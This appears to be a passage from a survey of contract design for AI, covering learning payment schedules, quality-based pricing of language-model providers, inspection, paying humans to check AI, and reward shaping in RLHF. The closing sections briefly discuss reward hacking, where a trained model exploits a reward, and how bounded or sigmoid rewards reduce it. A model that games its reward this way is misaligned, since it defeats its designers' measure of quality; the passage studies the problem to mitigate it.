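With a general schedule, raising a single payment can make the agent switch to an action that is worse for the principal. If the principal changes (0, 0, 3) to (0, 0.1, 3), the agent switches to action 2 and the principal's payoff drops from 3.5 to 2.45. Zhu and colleagues show that it is still safe to move every payment the same fraction of the way towards the outcome's full value. A tenth of the way from (0, 0, 3) to (0, 1, 7) is (0, 0.1, 3.4). The agent still takes action 3, and the principal keeps 3.15, nine tenths of what she had. This works because the change gives the agent a tenth of whatever the principal was keeping, so the agent can only switch to an action that would have left the principal at least as much under the old schedule.

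Raising the share moves a linear schedule towards full value, so the whole class lies along one safe line. Bounded schedules form a space with one dimension per outcome, and only a narrow cone of directions from each point is safe. The number of cones needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhu and colleagues point out that some classes fall between these two. For example, the principal could fix a few patterns for what she keeps of each outcome and learn only which pattern to use and how far to scale it. The grid method still works for such a class, with one grid per pattern.

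The lower bound comes from problems in which the agent has a vast number of actions and takes each one only under a small region of schedules. There are about (1/ε)^(m−1) such regions. One action costs the agent slightly less than it seems to, and the principal gains about ε if she finds the region that induces it. Trials outside that region give her no information about it, and inside it she needs about 1/ε² trials to distinguish the gain from chance. The search therefore takes about (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds.

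Ai and colleagues match this figure with a method that does not rely on safe directions. When the principal raises only one outcome's payment, that outcome never becomes less likely, even if her own payoff jumps. Their method therefore adds each outcome's payment, measured relative to a reference outcome, to its probability, and searches over these sums. Two schedules with similar sums have similar payments and similar probabilities, so they bring similar payoffs.

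### Pseudo-dimension: the size of a class

*The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) gives the principal better data. She sees a sample of past agents, including each one's costs and outcome probabilities, and has to choose one schedule for the population they came from. She may overfit, choosing a schedule that suits the sample but not the population. This is more likely with a larger class of schedules, and pseudo-dimension measures how large a class is in this sense.

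Suppose two types of agent, A and B, produce an outcome of 1 if they work and 0 otherwise. A works for a share of at least 0.2 and B for a share of at least 0.4. The target payoff is 0.4 from A, which the principal reaches with any share from 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.2 from B, which she reaches with any share from 0.4 to 0.8. A share of 0.3 meets the target only for A, 0.7 only for B, 0.5 for both and 0.1 for neither. The class contains a schedule for each of these four patterns, so it *shatters* this pair of types. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set of types that the class shatters.

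Linear schedules cannot shatter three types that each meet their target on a single interval. Three intervals divide the line of schedules into at most seven pieces, each giving one pattern of met and missed targets, but shattering three types requires all eight patterns. With n actions, each type can meet its target on up to n separate intervals, so k types divide the line into at most roughly 2kn pieces. Shattering them requires 2ᵏ patterns, so k is at most of order log n.

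| Class | Pseudo-dimension | Sampled agents needed for a loss of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | log n | 1/ε² |
| Bounded | m log n | m/ε² |
| Unbounded | m log n | no finite number is enough |

The table leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors. For a loss of 0.1 with ten outcomes, a bounded schedule needs on the order of 1,000 sampled agents, compared with 100 billion rounds when the principal sees only outcomes. Dütting and colleagues conclude that finding out what each action does takes far more data than learning how agents vary.

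They do not discuss polynomial schedules, but their argument also applies to them. Its bound depends on how many numbers the principal can adjust, provided that payments are weighted sums of those numbers. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, so its pseudo-dimension is at most of order d log n for a fixed d, even with a hundred outcomes. By this measure, a quadratic schedule is only slightly harder to learn than a linear one.

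The principal can also shrink a class by allowing only shares that are multiples of ε. She loses at most ε, and if ε is above 1/n, the pseudo-dimension falls from order log n to order log(1/ε). Dütting and colleagues prove that no class that comes within ε of the linear optimum can have a pseudo-dimension of lower order than this. The same trade-off holds for bounded schedules when ε is small, with the pseudo-dimension multiplied by m.

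These losses are differences between payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the approximation ratio divides one payoff by another. In the equal revenue example with four actions, the top outcome is worth 1,000, so the linear payoff of 1 and the unrestricted payoff of 3.7 become 0.001 and 0.0037 on this scale. A principal who learns to within 0.01 could not tell them apart, so the cases that look worst for linear schedules hardly matter at this accuracy.

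Unbounded schedules have the same pseudo-dimension as bounded ones, yet Dütting and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to learn a good one. The usual guarantee requires a limit on how much a schedule can lose, and unbounded payments remove that limit. The schedule described earlier, for example, paid 996,300 for an outcome of 1,001. If one agent in 100,000 could produce that outcome every time at no cost, the schedule would lose about 10 per agent on average to this type, more than the 3.7 it was meant to earn. A sample of 1,000 agents would miss this type 99% of the time. With larger payments, even rarer types can cause the principal large losses.

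### Conditions that make larger classes easier

Several results avoid the exponential cost by assuming more about the agents. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, collect most of the known rates:

| Assumption | Regret for bounded schedules |
|---|---|
| None | S^(m/(m+1)) |
| n actions | mⁿ × S^(4/5) |
| Costlier actions dominate cheaper ones, with diminishing returns | m^(11/21) × S^(20/21) |
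| Agents differ only in cost per unit of effort, with no cost too common | S^(3/4), times a polynomial in the size of the problem |
| The same differences in cost, but only two actions | S^(2/3) |
| Two actions and one fixed, unknown cost | S^(1/2) |

The first two special assumptions help less than they appear to in the table. With three actions and ten outcomes, the factor mⁿ is 1,000, and the guarantee beats the general one only if the principal wants an average loss below about 0.003. The rate under diminishing returns beats the general rate only when there are more than twenty outcomes. Both results predate the improvement to the general rate by Ai and colleagues, and faster methods may exist for both.

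A good schedule is easier to learn when agents differ only in cost, because agents with similar costs respond to a schedule in similar ways. In *Single-dimensional Contract Design*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2025) group agents into a limited number of cost levels and learn how common each level is. Their method needs costs to be spread out, because many agents with exactly the same cost could all change their action at once.

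When agents can only work or shirk, Poiani and colleagues reduce the search to a single number, the difference in expected pay between the two actions. That difference determines which agents work, and the principal can calculate the cheapest schedule that creates it. The number of outcomes then does not affect the rate, even if the agents' costs follow no stable distribution. However, the principal must already know the outcome probabilities of both actions, which are the hardest information to learn.

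When all agents are identical, the principal can use linear schedules to gather that information and then choose from a larger class. Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, has her post many different shares and record how often each outcome occurs. In the running example, she would see the average outcome rise from 0 to 4 at a share of 1/4 and from 4 to 6 at a share of 1/2. By the earlier formula for switching points, the extra cost is the share times the extra outcome:

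- action 2 costs 1/4 × 4 = 1;
- action 3 costs 1 more, because 1/2 × 2 = 1.

She now knows the costs and has estimates of the probabilities, so she can solve the usual linear programs and find (0, 0, 3). The number of rounds she needs grows only polynomially with the accuracy she wants. She cannot use this method to discover actions that no share induces, such as the middle action in the earlier example with outcomes 1, 3 and 6. Zuo rules out such actions by assuming that effort varies continuously and has diminishing returns.

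For agents who differ, Zuo gives conditions under which the principal's payoff from monotone, bounded schedules changes smoothly with the payments, without jumps. She still has to search over one payment per outcome. Smoothness helps more with linear schedules, where she chooses only the fraction she keeps. If her payoff has a single smooth peak, this is the same problem as setting a price for customers whose demand is unknown, so regret falls from S^(2/3) to about √S.

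An agent who returns every round may also work badly on purpose while pay is low, to make the principal raise it. Zuo shows that regret can stay near √S even then, if the agent values later rewards less than earlier ones.

### When the agent is learning too

Suppose now that the principal knows the problem and the agent is the one learning by trial. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study a *mean-based* learner, which almost always takes an action whose total payoff over all past rounds would have been among the highest. Several common learning algorithms behave like this. In their example, success is worth 1:

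| Action | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The agent switches to action 2 at a share of 1/3 and to action 3 at a share of 2/3. Either share earns the principal 1/3 per round, the most a fixed schedule can earn her.

She can do better by paying just over 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards. In the first half, the agent takes action 3 and earns about 1/6 per round. When the payments stop, actions 2 and 3 have the same past total, about S/12. Each unpaid round then lowers action 3's total by 1/2 but action 2's by only 1/6, so the agent moves to action 2. Action 2's total takes another S/2 rounds to reach zero, and until then action 2 looks at least as good as idling, so the agent works unpaid for the whole second half.

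The principal gets 1/3 per round in the first half and 1/2 in the second. Her average is 5/12, 25% more than under the best fixed schedule. The agent ends with nothing because it loses in the second half what it earned in the first. In effect, it responds to the average share so far, which falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the principal uses only linear schedules, an optimal plan is always to offer one share for a while and then zero. They call this a *free-fall* contract. The same is true if she starts from any other schedule and only scales it up or down. If she can also change its shape, other plans are sometimes better.

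The free-fall contract can also benefit the agent. Guruganesh and colleagues construct problems with n actions in which it raises the principal's payoff by a factor of order n, and the agent's by a factor of order log n, compared with the best fixed schedule. As in the equal revenue construction, every switching point gives the principal about the same payoff, so a fixed schedule may well induce an action with low welfare. Under the free-fall contract, the principal starts with the highest-welfare action because she can recover the cost from unpaid work later. She stops while the agent's average share is still high enough to leave it better off.

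The plan depends on knowing when the relationship will end. In the example, the principal gains nothing over a fixed schedule if the relationship ends halfway through. If it lasts twice as long as she expected and she keeps paying nothing, the agent eventually idles and her average falls to 5/24. Guruganesh and colleagues show that her guaranteed advantage shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens.

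Changing the schedule over time does not help against every learning agent. An ordinary *no-regret* learner does about as well as if it had taken the best single action throughout. The agent in the example meets this standard, since no single action would have earned it more than zero. A *no-swap-regret* learner also does about as well as if it had replaced any one of its actions with another throughout. The agent in the example does not meet this second standard, because idling whenever it took action 2 would have saved it S/12. Against a no-swap-regret learner, no changing schedule beats the best fixed one. In problems where both sides gain from a free-fall contract, this learner misses out on that gain and gets only what the fixed schedule would have paid.

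An agent that reads the current schedule and works out its best action is immune as well, because it stops working as soon as the pay stops. An AI supplier can do this if it sees the terms before each job. The risk is to agents that have to infer from past rewards which actions are paid.

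## Paying for AI work: shares, thresholds and inspection

Most providers of language models charge a fixed rate per token. A provider paid the same rate whichever model it runs earns the most by running the cheapest one it can without the customer noticing, and it also earns more when answers are longer than necessary. A customer would struggle to prove that a provider had switched models, because even the best model sometimes gives a poor answer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest that AI pricing may be an early practice that became the norm without being the best available.

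Here, a company that wants money takes the hidden action, so the remedy does not depend on whether a model responds to stated pay.

### Pay as a statistical test

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying for quality instead. An automated evaluator scores each response, for example by running tests on a program or by having another language model mark an essay. The contract sets a payment for each score. The user looks for the cheapest contract that gets the provider to run its best model.

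Suppose she pays B if a response passes some test and nothing if it fails. Let TP be the probability that the best model passes and FP the probability that a cheaper model does. Using the best model raises the provider's expected pay by B × (TP − FP). If it also costs b more to run, then:

- B must be at least b / (TP − FP);
- the expected payment, B × TP, is at least b / (1 − FP/TP).

FP is the false positive rate, and 1 − TP is the false negative rate. A user can minimise the top payment by choosing the test with the smallest sum of these two rates, or minimise average pay by choosing the test with the smallest ratio of FP to TP. Saig and colleagues prove that these rules cover every contract, because a payment between zero and B works like a test that the response passes with some probability. With several cheaper models, FP is the highest of their pass rates.

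The result extends one from *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Nir Rosenfeld, 2023) for two actions and a principal who wants to keep the largest payment low. That paper also used threshold contracts, which pay a fixed sum if the score is above a set level. These contracts are a much older idea in economics, and they are optimal for keeping the largest payment low if the scores have the monotone likelihood ratio property. Some providers already offer something similar when they let a dissatisfied user regenerate a response for free.

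### When the user does not know the provider's costs

A user rarely knows what a model costs to run. Saig and colleagues assume only that she knows an upper limit, b, on the difference in cost between the best model and the cheapest. A *cost-robust* contract makes the provider choose the best model for any costs within that limit. To guarantee this, the user has to assume that every inferior model costs as little as the cheapest one.

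Protecting against uncertainty about the agent's costs can be expensive. In the running example, action 3 costs 2, and the schedule (0, 0, 3) induces it when the principal knows that action 2 costs 1. If action 2 might cost nothing, she has to pay 6 for an outcome of 7. Her expected payment doubles from 2.5 to 5, and what she expects to keep falls from 3.5 to 1. A linear schedule with the same protection would have to give the agent the whole outcome.

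In general, if the best model costs between a and b more than each alternative, robustness multiplies the smallest possible top payment by at most b/a. In the example, a = 1 and b = 2, and robustness doubles the payment, which is the maximum increase.

Saig and colleagues measured the loss with three sizes of the open models Llama 2 and CodeLlama. They estimated energy costs of about $0.18, $0.24 and $0.64 per million tokens for the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On two sets of programming problems, where a program either passes its tests or fails, robustness raised the payment by about 15%. The cost differences account for this increase almost exactly, since the largest model costs $0.46 more than the smallest and $0.40 more than the middle one, and 0.46/0.40 is 1.15. If the provider also had a nearly free model, the user would have to allow for a difference of $0.64, and robustness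 would raise her payment by 60%.

The easier set of problems needed the higher payment because the models' pass rates were closer together on it. With a pass-or-fail test, the payment for a pass is the difference in the models' costs divided by the difference in their pass rates.

For conversation, Saig and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-part questions on which GPT-4 marks each response from 1 to 10. They restricted the contracts to monotone ones:

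| Aim | Costs known | Costs unknown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected pay | $4.19 | $4.82 | 15% |
| Lowest top payment | $6.16 | $6.63 | 8% |
| Lowest standard deviation of pay | $1.71 | $1.83 | 7% |

All amounts are per million tokens. The paper's stated 1.7% increase for the top payment does not match its dollar figures.

The contract with the lowest expected pay rewards only top marks. The best contract for keeping the largest payment or the variation in pay low has three levels: nothing for the worst mark, a base rate for most marks and a bonus for the top mark.

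Robustness accounts for only a small part of the expected payment of $4.82. That payment is more than seven times the energy cost of the best model, mainly because the marks hardly distinguish the models. The payments imply that the largest model earns the top mark about 39% of the time and a cheaper one about 36%. The user has to make that gap of less than four percentage points worth $0.46 to the provider.

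Dropping the monotone restriction cuts expected pay from $4.82 to $0.92. This apparent saving depends on a contract that pays only for one mark, which earns $73.40 and is given about one time in 80. The best model received that mark about twice as often as a cheaper one, but on a benchmark with 80 questions the difference comes from a handful of responses, and a new sample could easily reverse it.

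### A share of the value, with a choice of model and token budget

Choosing a model is only part of the provider's hidden action if it also decides how long the model should think. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* assumes that a model's accuracy, in percent, after x tokens is

M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. Tokens cost the agent c each, and the principal pays a share α of the value of the accuracy. The scale makes one percentage point worth 1.

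The agent adds tokens until the next one earns only what it costs, so αMk·e^(−kx) = c. Writing τ for c/(Mk), this gives

x = (1/k) × ln(α/τ).

If the agent's share α is τ or less, the first token costs the agent more than it earns, so the agent does nothing. Above τ, accuracy is M(1 − τ/α) and the principal keeps (1 − α) × M(1 − τ/α). With a single model, the principal's best choice of α is √τ, which leaves her M(1 − √τ)². This has the same form as Carroll's worst-case guarantee, although the principal here knows everything except the agent's choices.

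Real models also use some tokens before they produce any correct answers. These *burn-in* tokens are a fixed cost, so they raise the share at which the agent starts work but not the number of tokens it adds after the burn-in.

With two models, the agent compares its best payoff from each. The better model usually needs a larger share before it is worth using. The paper fits its curves to open models on MATH, a set of competition problems. For the versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the fitted values are:

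| Model | M | k | Burn-in tokens | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 50 | 0.00529 | 134 | 0.005 |
| 3B | 82 | 0.00473 | 177 | 0.020 |

For the 1B model, τ is 0.019, but the burn-in means that the agent stays idle until its share reaches about 0.05. It switches to the 3B model at a share of 0.367. The formulas then give:

| Share | Model | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff |
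|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | none | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 1B | 509 | 43% | 3 | 37.2 |
| Just below 0.367 | 1B | 695 | 47% | 14 | 30.0 |
| 0.367 | 3B | 592 | 70% | 14 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 3B | 804 | 78% | 62 | 0 |

The principal should offer a share of 0.367, even though the agent then writes about 100 fewer tokens than it would at a slightly lower share. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to the quality she is buying.

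If the principal could see which model the agent used, she could insist on the 3B model and pay a share of only 0.23, which would leave her 49.0. When the choice is hidden, she gets 4.4 less, or 9%. The loss is larger on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the agent doesn't switch to the 3B model until its share reaches 0.589. The principal gets 13.5 if she induces the agent to use the 3B model, 12.4 if she settles for the 1B model and 18.2 if she can see the choice.

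If she pays for each question separately, these losses do not come from using a linear schedule. Each answer is either right or worth nothing, and no schedule beats a share of the value in that case, as shown earlier. She could do better only by making pay depend on several answers at once.

The paper also tests whether simple learning programs find these strategies. After 2,000 rounds of 16 questions, the agent's program switched models at a share of 0.409 on MATH, compared with the predicted 0.367. For most pairs of models, the learned and predicted switching points were within about 15% of each other. A second program, playing the principal, then found a share close to the best one.

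The accuracy curves fit the data well, but the prices are invented. The paper sets the cheaper model's cost at 0.005 per token in every pair and usually chooses the other model's cost so that the agent switches between the two. In one exception, the agent prefers the cheaper model even when it keeps the whole value. In another, the more expensive model is so much more productive that the agent never uses the cheaper one. The results illustrate how such a market could work, but a buyer can't use them to decide what share to offer today.

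### Paying for a closer look

So far, we have assumed that the principal sees the outcome for free. But checking AI work can cost more than producing it, so she may want to check only when a quick look leaves her unsure. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, she sees a free, coarse signal, such as the length of an answer, and can pay for a finer evaluation. The contract states in advance which signals will lead her to inspect the work and what she will pay the agent in each case.

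Inspection costs remove a guarantee that linear schedules otherwise provide. In the standard model with n actions, some linear schedule brings the principal at least 1/n of the highest welfare. The paper gives a small example in which she gets nothing:

- Idling costs the agent nothing and produces nothing.
- Working costs the agent 1 and produces an outcome worth 2 to the principal.
- The free signal is always the same, and an inspection that reveals the outcome costs her 1.

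If she could see the outcome for free, a share of 1/2 would get the agent to work and leave her 1. But she cannot pay a share of a value she has not measured, so the agent idles unless she pays for an inspection. If she does, she pays 1 to the inspector and 1 to the agent, which leaves her nothing.

Random inspection reduces the principal's inspection costs, but there is no best contract, because she can always do better by inspecting less often and promising more. If she inspects half the time and pays 2 when she finds good work, the agent still expects 1 for working, but she spends only 1/2 on inspections and keeps 1/2. If she inspects one time in a hundred and pays 100, she keeps 0.99. Eventually the promised payments become so large that no real principal could offer them and few agents would accept them.

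The paper considers two restrictions that rule this out. In the first, the principal cannot commit to how often she inspects, so she inspects only when it is worthwhile at that moment. In the second, an inspection can reduce the payment but never raise it. Either restriction guarantees that a best contract exists. Under either one, the principal is again left with nothing in the small example, but random inspection still saves money in some larger problems.

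Computing a good contract is also difficult. In general, no efficient algorithm can come within any constant factor of the best payoff unless P = NP. The problem is manageable if the agent has few actions, or if the two evaluations are independent and the principal wants the most expensive action. In the second case, she needs to pay for at most one signal and one inspected outcome.

The paper tests the idea on answers from three OpenAI models to the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark. The free signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. To inspect an answer, people compare it with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that wins the comparison is worth an assumed $2. Under the best contract, the principal pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspects every short answer and pays $0.47 if it wins. The principal keeps about $1.00 per answer, 14%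 more than under the best contract that does not adapt.

This result assumes that the provider does not adjust the length of its answers to suit the contract. But length is one of the easiest things for a language model to change, and if the provider shortened its answers, more of them would be inspected at the principal's expense.

Tests on software are harder to game. The paper uses success rates from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, to simulate a buyer who runs two tests and can pay for eight more. When the extra tests are cheap, she should run them if the code passes both of the first two. When they cost more, she should run them only if the code fails both, presumably because the best model rarely fails both. When they cost more still, she should not run them.

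### Contracts over many steps

An agent working through a long task makes many choices that the principal cannot see, and each outcome affects what the agent can do next. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lets the principal offer a new contract at every step, with any non-negative payment for each outcome. It assumes that she cannot commit to later contracts in advance, so at each step she offers the contract that is best for her from then on.

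A two-step example shows what this costs the principal. At each step, the agent can work at a cost of 0.8 and succeed 90% of the time, or idle at no cost and succeed 10% of the time. Each success is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If she pays 1 per success, which is just enough to make the agent work, she keeps an average of 0.5 per step, or 1 in total. The agent earns an average of 0.1 per step after the cost of working.

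She would do better if she could threaten to pay nothing at the second step after a failure at the first. The agent would then have another 0.1 to lose by failing, so she could cut the first payment to 0.9 and expect to earn 1.056 in total. But after a failure, she would earn more by paying for work than by carrying out the threat, so the agent has no reason to believe her.

The paper's method finds the contracts by alternating between computing the agent's best response and improving the principal's offers. If it solves both parts exactly, it finds the equilibrium of a T-step task in at most T + 1 rounds. With learned estimates, small errors could make the agent switch to a worse action, but the paper shows that small extra payments can prevent this. On randomly generated tasks, the principal came within 1–2% of her best payoff even without these payments, although she chose the best action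 to induce in only about 90% of situations.

The paper then studies two agents in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A coin of a player's own colour is worth 1 to it and any other coin 0.2, so selfish players take coins that are worth more to their partner. A principal who wanted the highest total reward while paying as little as possible learned payments that achieved the best possible total during training and amounted to just over 30% of it. New agents trained from scratch on these payments did nearly as well.

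With the same budget, a scheme that paid a constant share of the total reward achieved much less, because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others. This is a real drawback of a fixed share, but the comparison favours the flexible scheme because, in this part of the study, the principal sees exactly what both agents do and can pay for the right move directly.

Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, keep the share but let it change from step to step. Their agents differ in hidden ability, which multiplies whatever they produce, and all of them get the same share at any given moment. The principal maximises her own income minus a penalty for inequality, which is the variance of wealth across herself and the agents. In a version of the Coin Game where acting has a cost, the results were:

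| Principal | Total welfare | Wealth of the poorest party | Equality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises only her own income | 3.4 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| Always pays a share of 2/3 | 45.5 | 11.2 | 0.95 |
| Penalised for inequality | 45.5 | 14.7 | 0.99 |

The selfish principal earned less for herself than she would have under the constant share, which would have let her keep a third of everything the agents produced. That third would have been at least 15, more than the whole group earned under her contracts. Her learning process lowered the agents' share until they had little reason to act.

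A constant share of 2/3 produced as much welfare as the learned share, so learning improved only the distribution. In a more complex game of gathering resources, trading and building houses, the learned share produced a total welfare of 306, against 181 for the constant share. But that result came from the best of three penalty strengths and varied widely between runs. The other two gave 152 and 174, both below the constant share.

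### When the paid agent is a person checking an AI

The roles can also be reversed, so that an AI system does most of the work and a person earns money for catching its mistakes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon pointed out in 2025 that this person becomes harder to motivate as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li call this incentive collapse in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

Suppose the AI makes a mistake with probability p. A worker who puts in effort e catches it with probability e, at a personal cost of e²/2. If the worker earns R for each correct answer, effort only matters when the AI is wrong, so it adds Rpe to expected pay. The worker therefore chooses e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.8, which costs the worker 0.32, the principal has to pay:

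| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer | Expected pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 7.8 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.8 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 799.8 |

Nearly all of this money pays for answers the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues prove that any linear reward for accuracy must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For non-linear rewards that never fall when more answers are correct, they prove that a risk-neutral worker's expected pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), which is much slower but still has no limit.

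The non-linear result fails if the number of tasks can grow as the AI improves. Suppose the AI's error rate is 1% and the principal pays about 97.5 for a batch of 100 answers only if every one is correct. The worker again chooses an effort of 0.8, but the expected pay is now only about 0.8 per task. At an error rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 works equally well at the same pay per task. A batch of fixed size eventually fails as the AI improves, because most batches then contain no AI mistakes to catch. With large batches, however, the principal has to check every answer, and the worker loses the whole payment if a single one is wrong.

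Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to plant mistakes. With probability ρ, the principal shows the worker an AI answer she knows is wrong, and she pays a bonus B if the worker corrects it. The worker's effort is then ρB, whatever the AI's error rate. If one task in ten has a planted mistake and the bonus is 8, the worker exerts effort 0.8 and earns 0.64 per task on average.

The principal saves by paying only for corrections. If she could identify the AI's natural mistakes, a bonus for correcting those would also cost her 0.64 per task on average, but each bonus would have to be larger when mistakes were rarer. If she plants mistakes instead, the bonus can stay small, and she already knows the right answers.

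Planted errors must look like ordinary mistakes, or workers will check only the answers that seem suspicious. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine errors that people have already corrected, which are harder to spot than invented ones but limited in supply. Planted errors also use up paid time without producing new answers.

The method reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money in a simulated opinion survey and about 70% less in a simulated protein study. Only part of the saving comes from planted mistakes, because the method also chose which items to send to workers. The simulated workers followed the formulas above exactly, but real workers may not respond to a one-in-ten chance of a bonus as the formulas predict.

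### What each restriction gives up

These proposals limit the principal in different ways, and only some of them measure the cost.

| Work | Restriction | Reason for it | What the principal gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saig and colleagues | Monotone pay that works for any costs within a limit | Costs are private, and simple terms are easier to explain | 15% more expected pay for robustness; the cost of monotone pay is uncertain |
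| *Contracting for LLM Delegation* | A fixed share | It leaves one number to choose and learn | Nothing on single right-or-wrong answers; unknown for batches |
| *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* | Inspection that does not depend on chance | Random inspection leads to unlimited promises | At most the average cost of inspecting every signal |
| *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | No threats that she would not carry out | Agents would not believe them | About 5% in the two-step example |
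| Tłuczek and colleagues | One share for all agents | She cannot see their abilities | The gain from individual terms, which the paper does not measure |
| Yin and colleagues | Bonuses only for planted mistakes | Pay for accuracy mostly rewards the AI's work | The time that workers spend on the plants |

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* lets the principal decide whether the better model is worth its price, and on MMLU-Pro it barely is, whereas Saig and colleagues assume she wants the best model. A user who would have to pay $4.82 per million tokens to be sure of getting the best model should first work out what a smaller one would cost her, since the provider has much less to gain by replacing a model that is already cheap.

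## How far AI agents behave like the agent in the model

The provider in the last section responds to pay because it is a company that wants money. A model in training receives no money, and the designer gives up nothing of her own when she rewards it. Some results about reward schedules carry over to this case better than others.

### What the slope does in training

In the running example, a system that bears no cost and maximises its expected reward takes action 3, which has the highest expected outcome, whether the reward is x, 10x or x/100 + 5. Multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which option has the highest expected reward. The size of the slope matters only if the system weighs the reward against something else.

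For language models, that something is usually the penalty described in the first section. It grows as the model moves away from its starting policy, the probabilities with which it gave each response before this stage of training. Let p₀(y) be the starting probability of response y, r(y) its reward and β the weight of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

Σ p(y)r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y)).

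The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The solution is

p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a linear reward αx the exponent is αx/β, so doubling the share has the same effect as halving the penalty. The ratio α/β works like an inverse temperature in physics. At zero the model keeps its starting probabilities, and as the ratio grows it concentrates on the most valuable responses.

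In the earlier example of a political question, the neutral answer started at 10% and was worth 1 more than the slanted one. With β = 1, each unit of slope multiplies the odds of a neutral answer by e, or about 2.7:

| Slope | Neutral answers | Divergence from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 69% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 94% | 2.0 |

The agent in this model has no switching points, unlike the agent on the upper envelope, so a small error in the slope does the designer little harm. But no finite reward makes a response certain, and a response with a starting probability of zero never appears, whatever the reward.

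A linear reward still cannot single out a response of intermediate value. If responses worth 1, 3 and 6 start out equally likely, any positive slope pushes the probability of the response worth 3 below one third. A reward of five times the quadratic (x − 1)(6 − x)/6 raises that probability to 99%.

### Monotone rewards that favour different risks

If every response has a known value, any increasing function of that value ranks the responses in the same order. The order can change when a response may turn out well or badly. Here are the expected rewards of three options under three monotone schedules:

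| Option | Reward x | Reward x² | Reward x, capped at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain | 5 | 25 | **5** |
| 60% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | **6** | 60 | 3.6 |
| 20% chance of 20, otherwise 0 | 4 | **80** | 1.2 |

Each schedule favours a different option. A designer who caps the reward to discourage hacking therefore also makes the system more cautious, even if she doesn't want that. When the system is penalised for moving away from its starting policy, the schedule's shape matters even without uncertainty, because the gaps between rewards determine how much the policy's probabilities change.

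### The best reward under a cap

As the first section noted, Wang and colleagues found that the best reward between 0 and a cap B is a step function. A short calculation shows why. If the designer slightly raises the reward for response y, the average value that users receive changes in proportion to

p(y) × (u(y) − U),

where u(y) is the value of the response and U is the current average. She gains by raising the reward of every response that is better than average and cutting the reward of every response that is worse, until each reaches a limit. The threshold is therefore the average value that the model delivers after training on that same threshold.

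Suppose responses worth 1, 2 and 3 start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The linear reward in this table gives nothing for a 1, half the cap for a 2 and the full cap for a 3:

| Cap B/β | Average value before training | With the linear reward | With the best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.36 | 2.48 |

Under the lower cap, the best step gives the full reward for both a 2 and a 3. Under the higher cap, the trained model's average exceeds 2, so a 2 no longer gets any reward. In both cases the linear reward achieves more than 80% of the possible gain, although other starting probabilities could give a worse result.

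The cap also means that training can make a response at most e^(B/β) times as likely as it was, which is about 20 times when B/β is 3.

A sharp step is fragile because a small error near the threshold changes the reward from 0 to its full value, B. Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to B. They tested the sigmoid by steering two open 8-billion-parameter models while the models wrote, without retraining them. It achieved the highest average score in all six comparisons. In one, the average was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with the plain reward and 3.37 with the sigmoid. Capping the reward gave 2.96, because the best responses then had no advantage over good ones.

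The reward model used for steering also produced the main scores, so they partly measure how well the responses fit that model's scoring. GPT-4, acting as an independent judge, rated the new responses at least as good as the alternatives in about two thirds of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the new responses were better.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tests bounded rewards during training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. Raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the measured reward, but the model's responses won comparisons more often. Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. We would expect this from the formula above, since both changes reduce the largest possible value of r/β.

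Sigmoids centred on the starting model's typical reward did better than uncentred ones. Centring puts the steepest part of the curve where training begins. The rule that adding a constant changes nothing still holds, because the centring happens before the curve is applied. A curve that started slowly and then flattened abruptly gave poor early results and led to hacking later.

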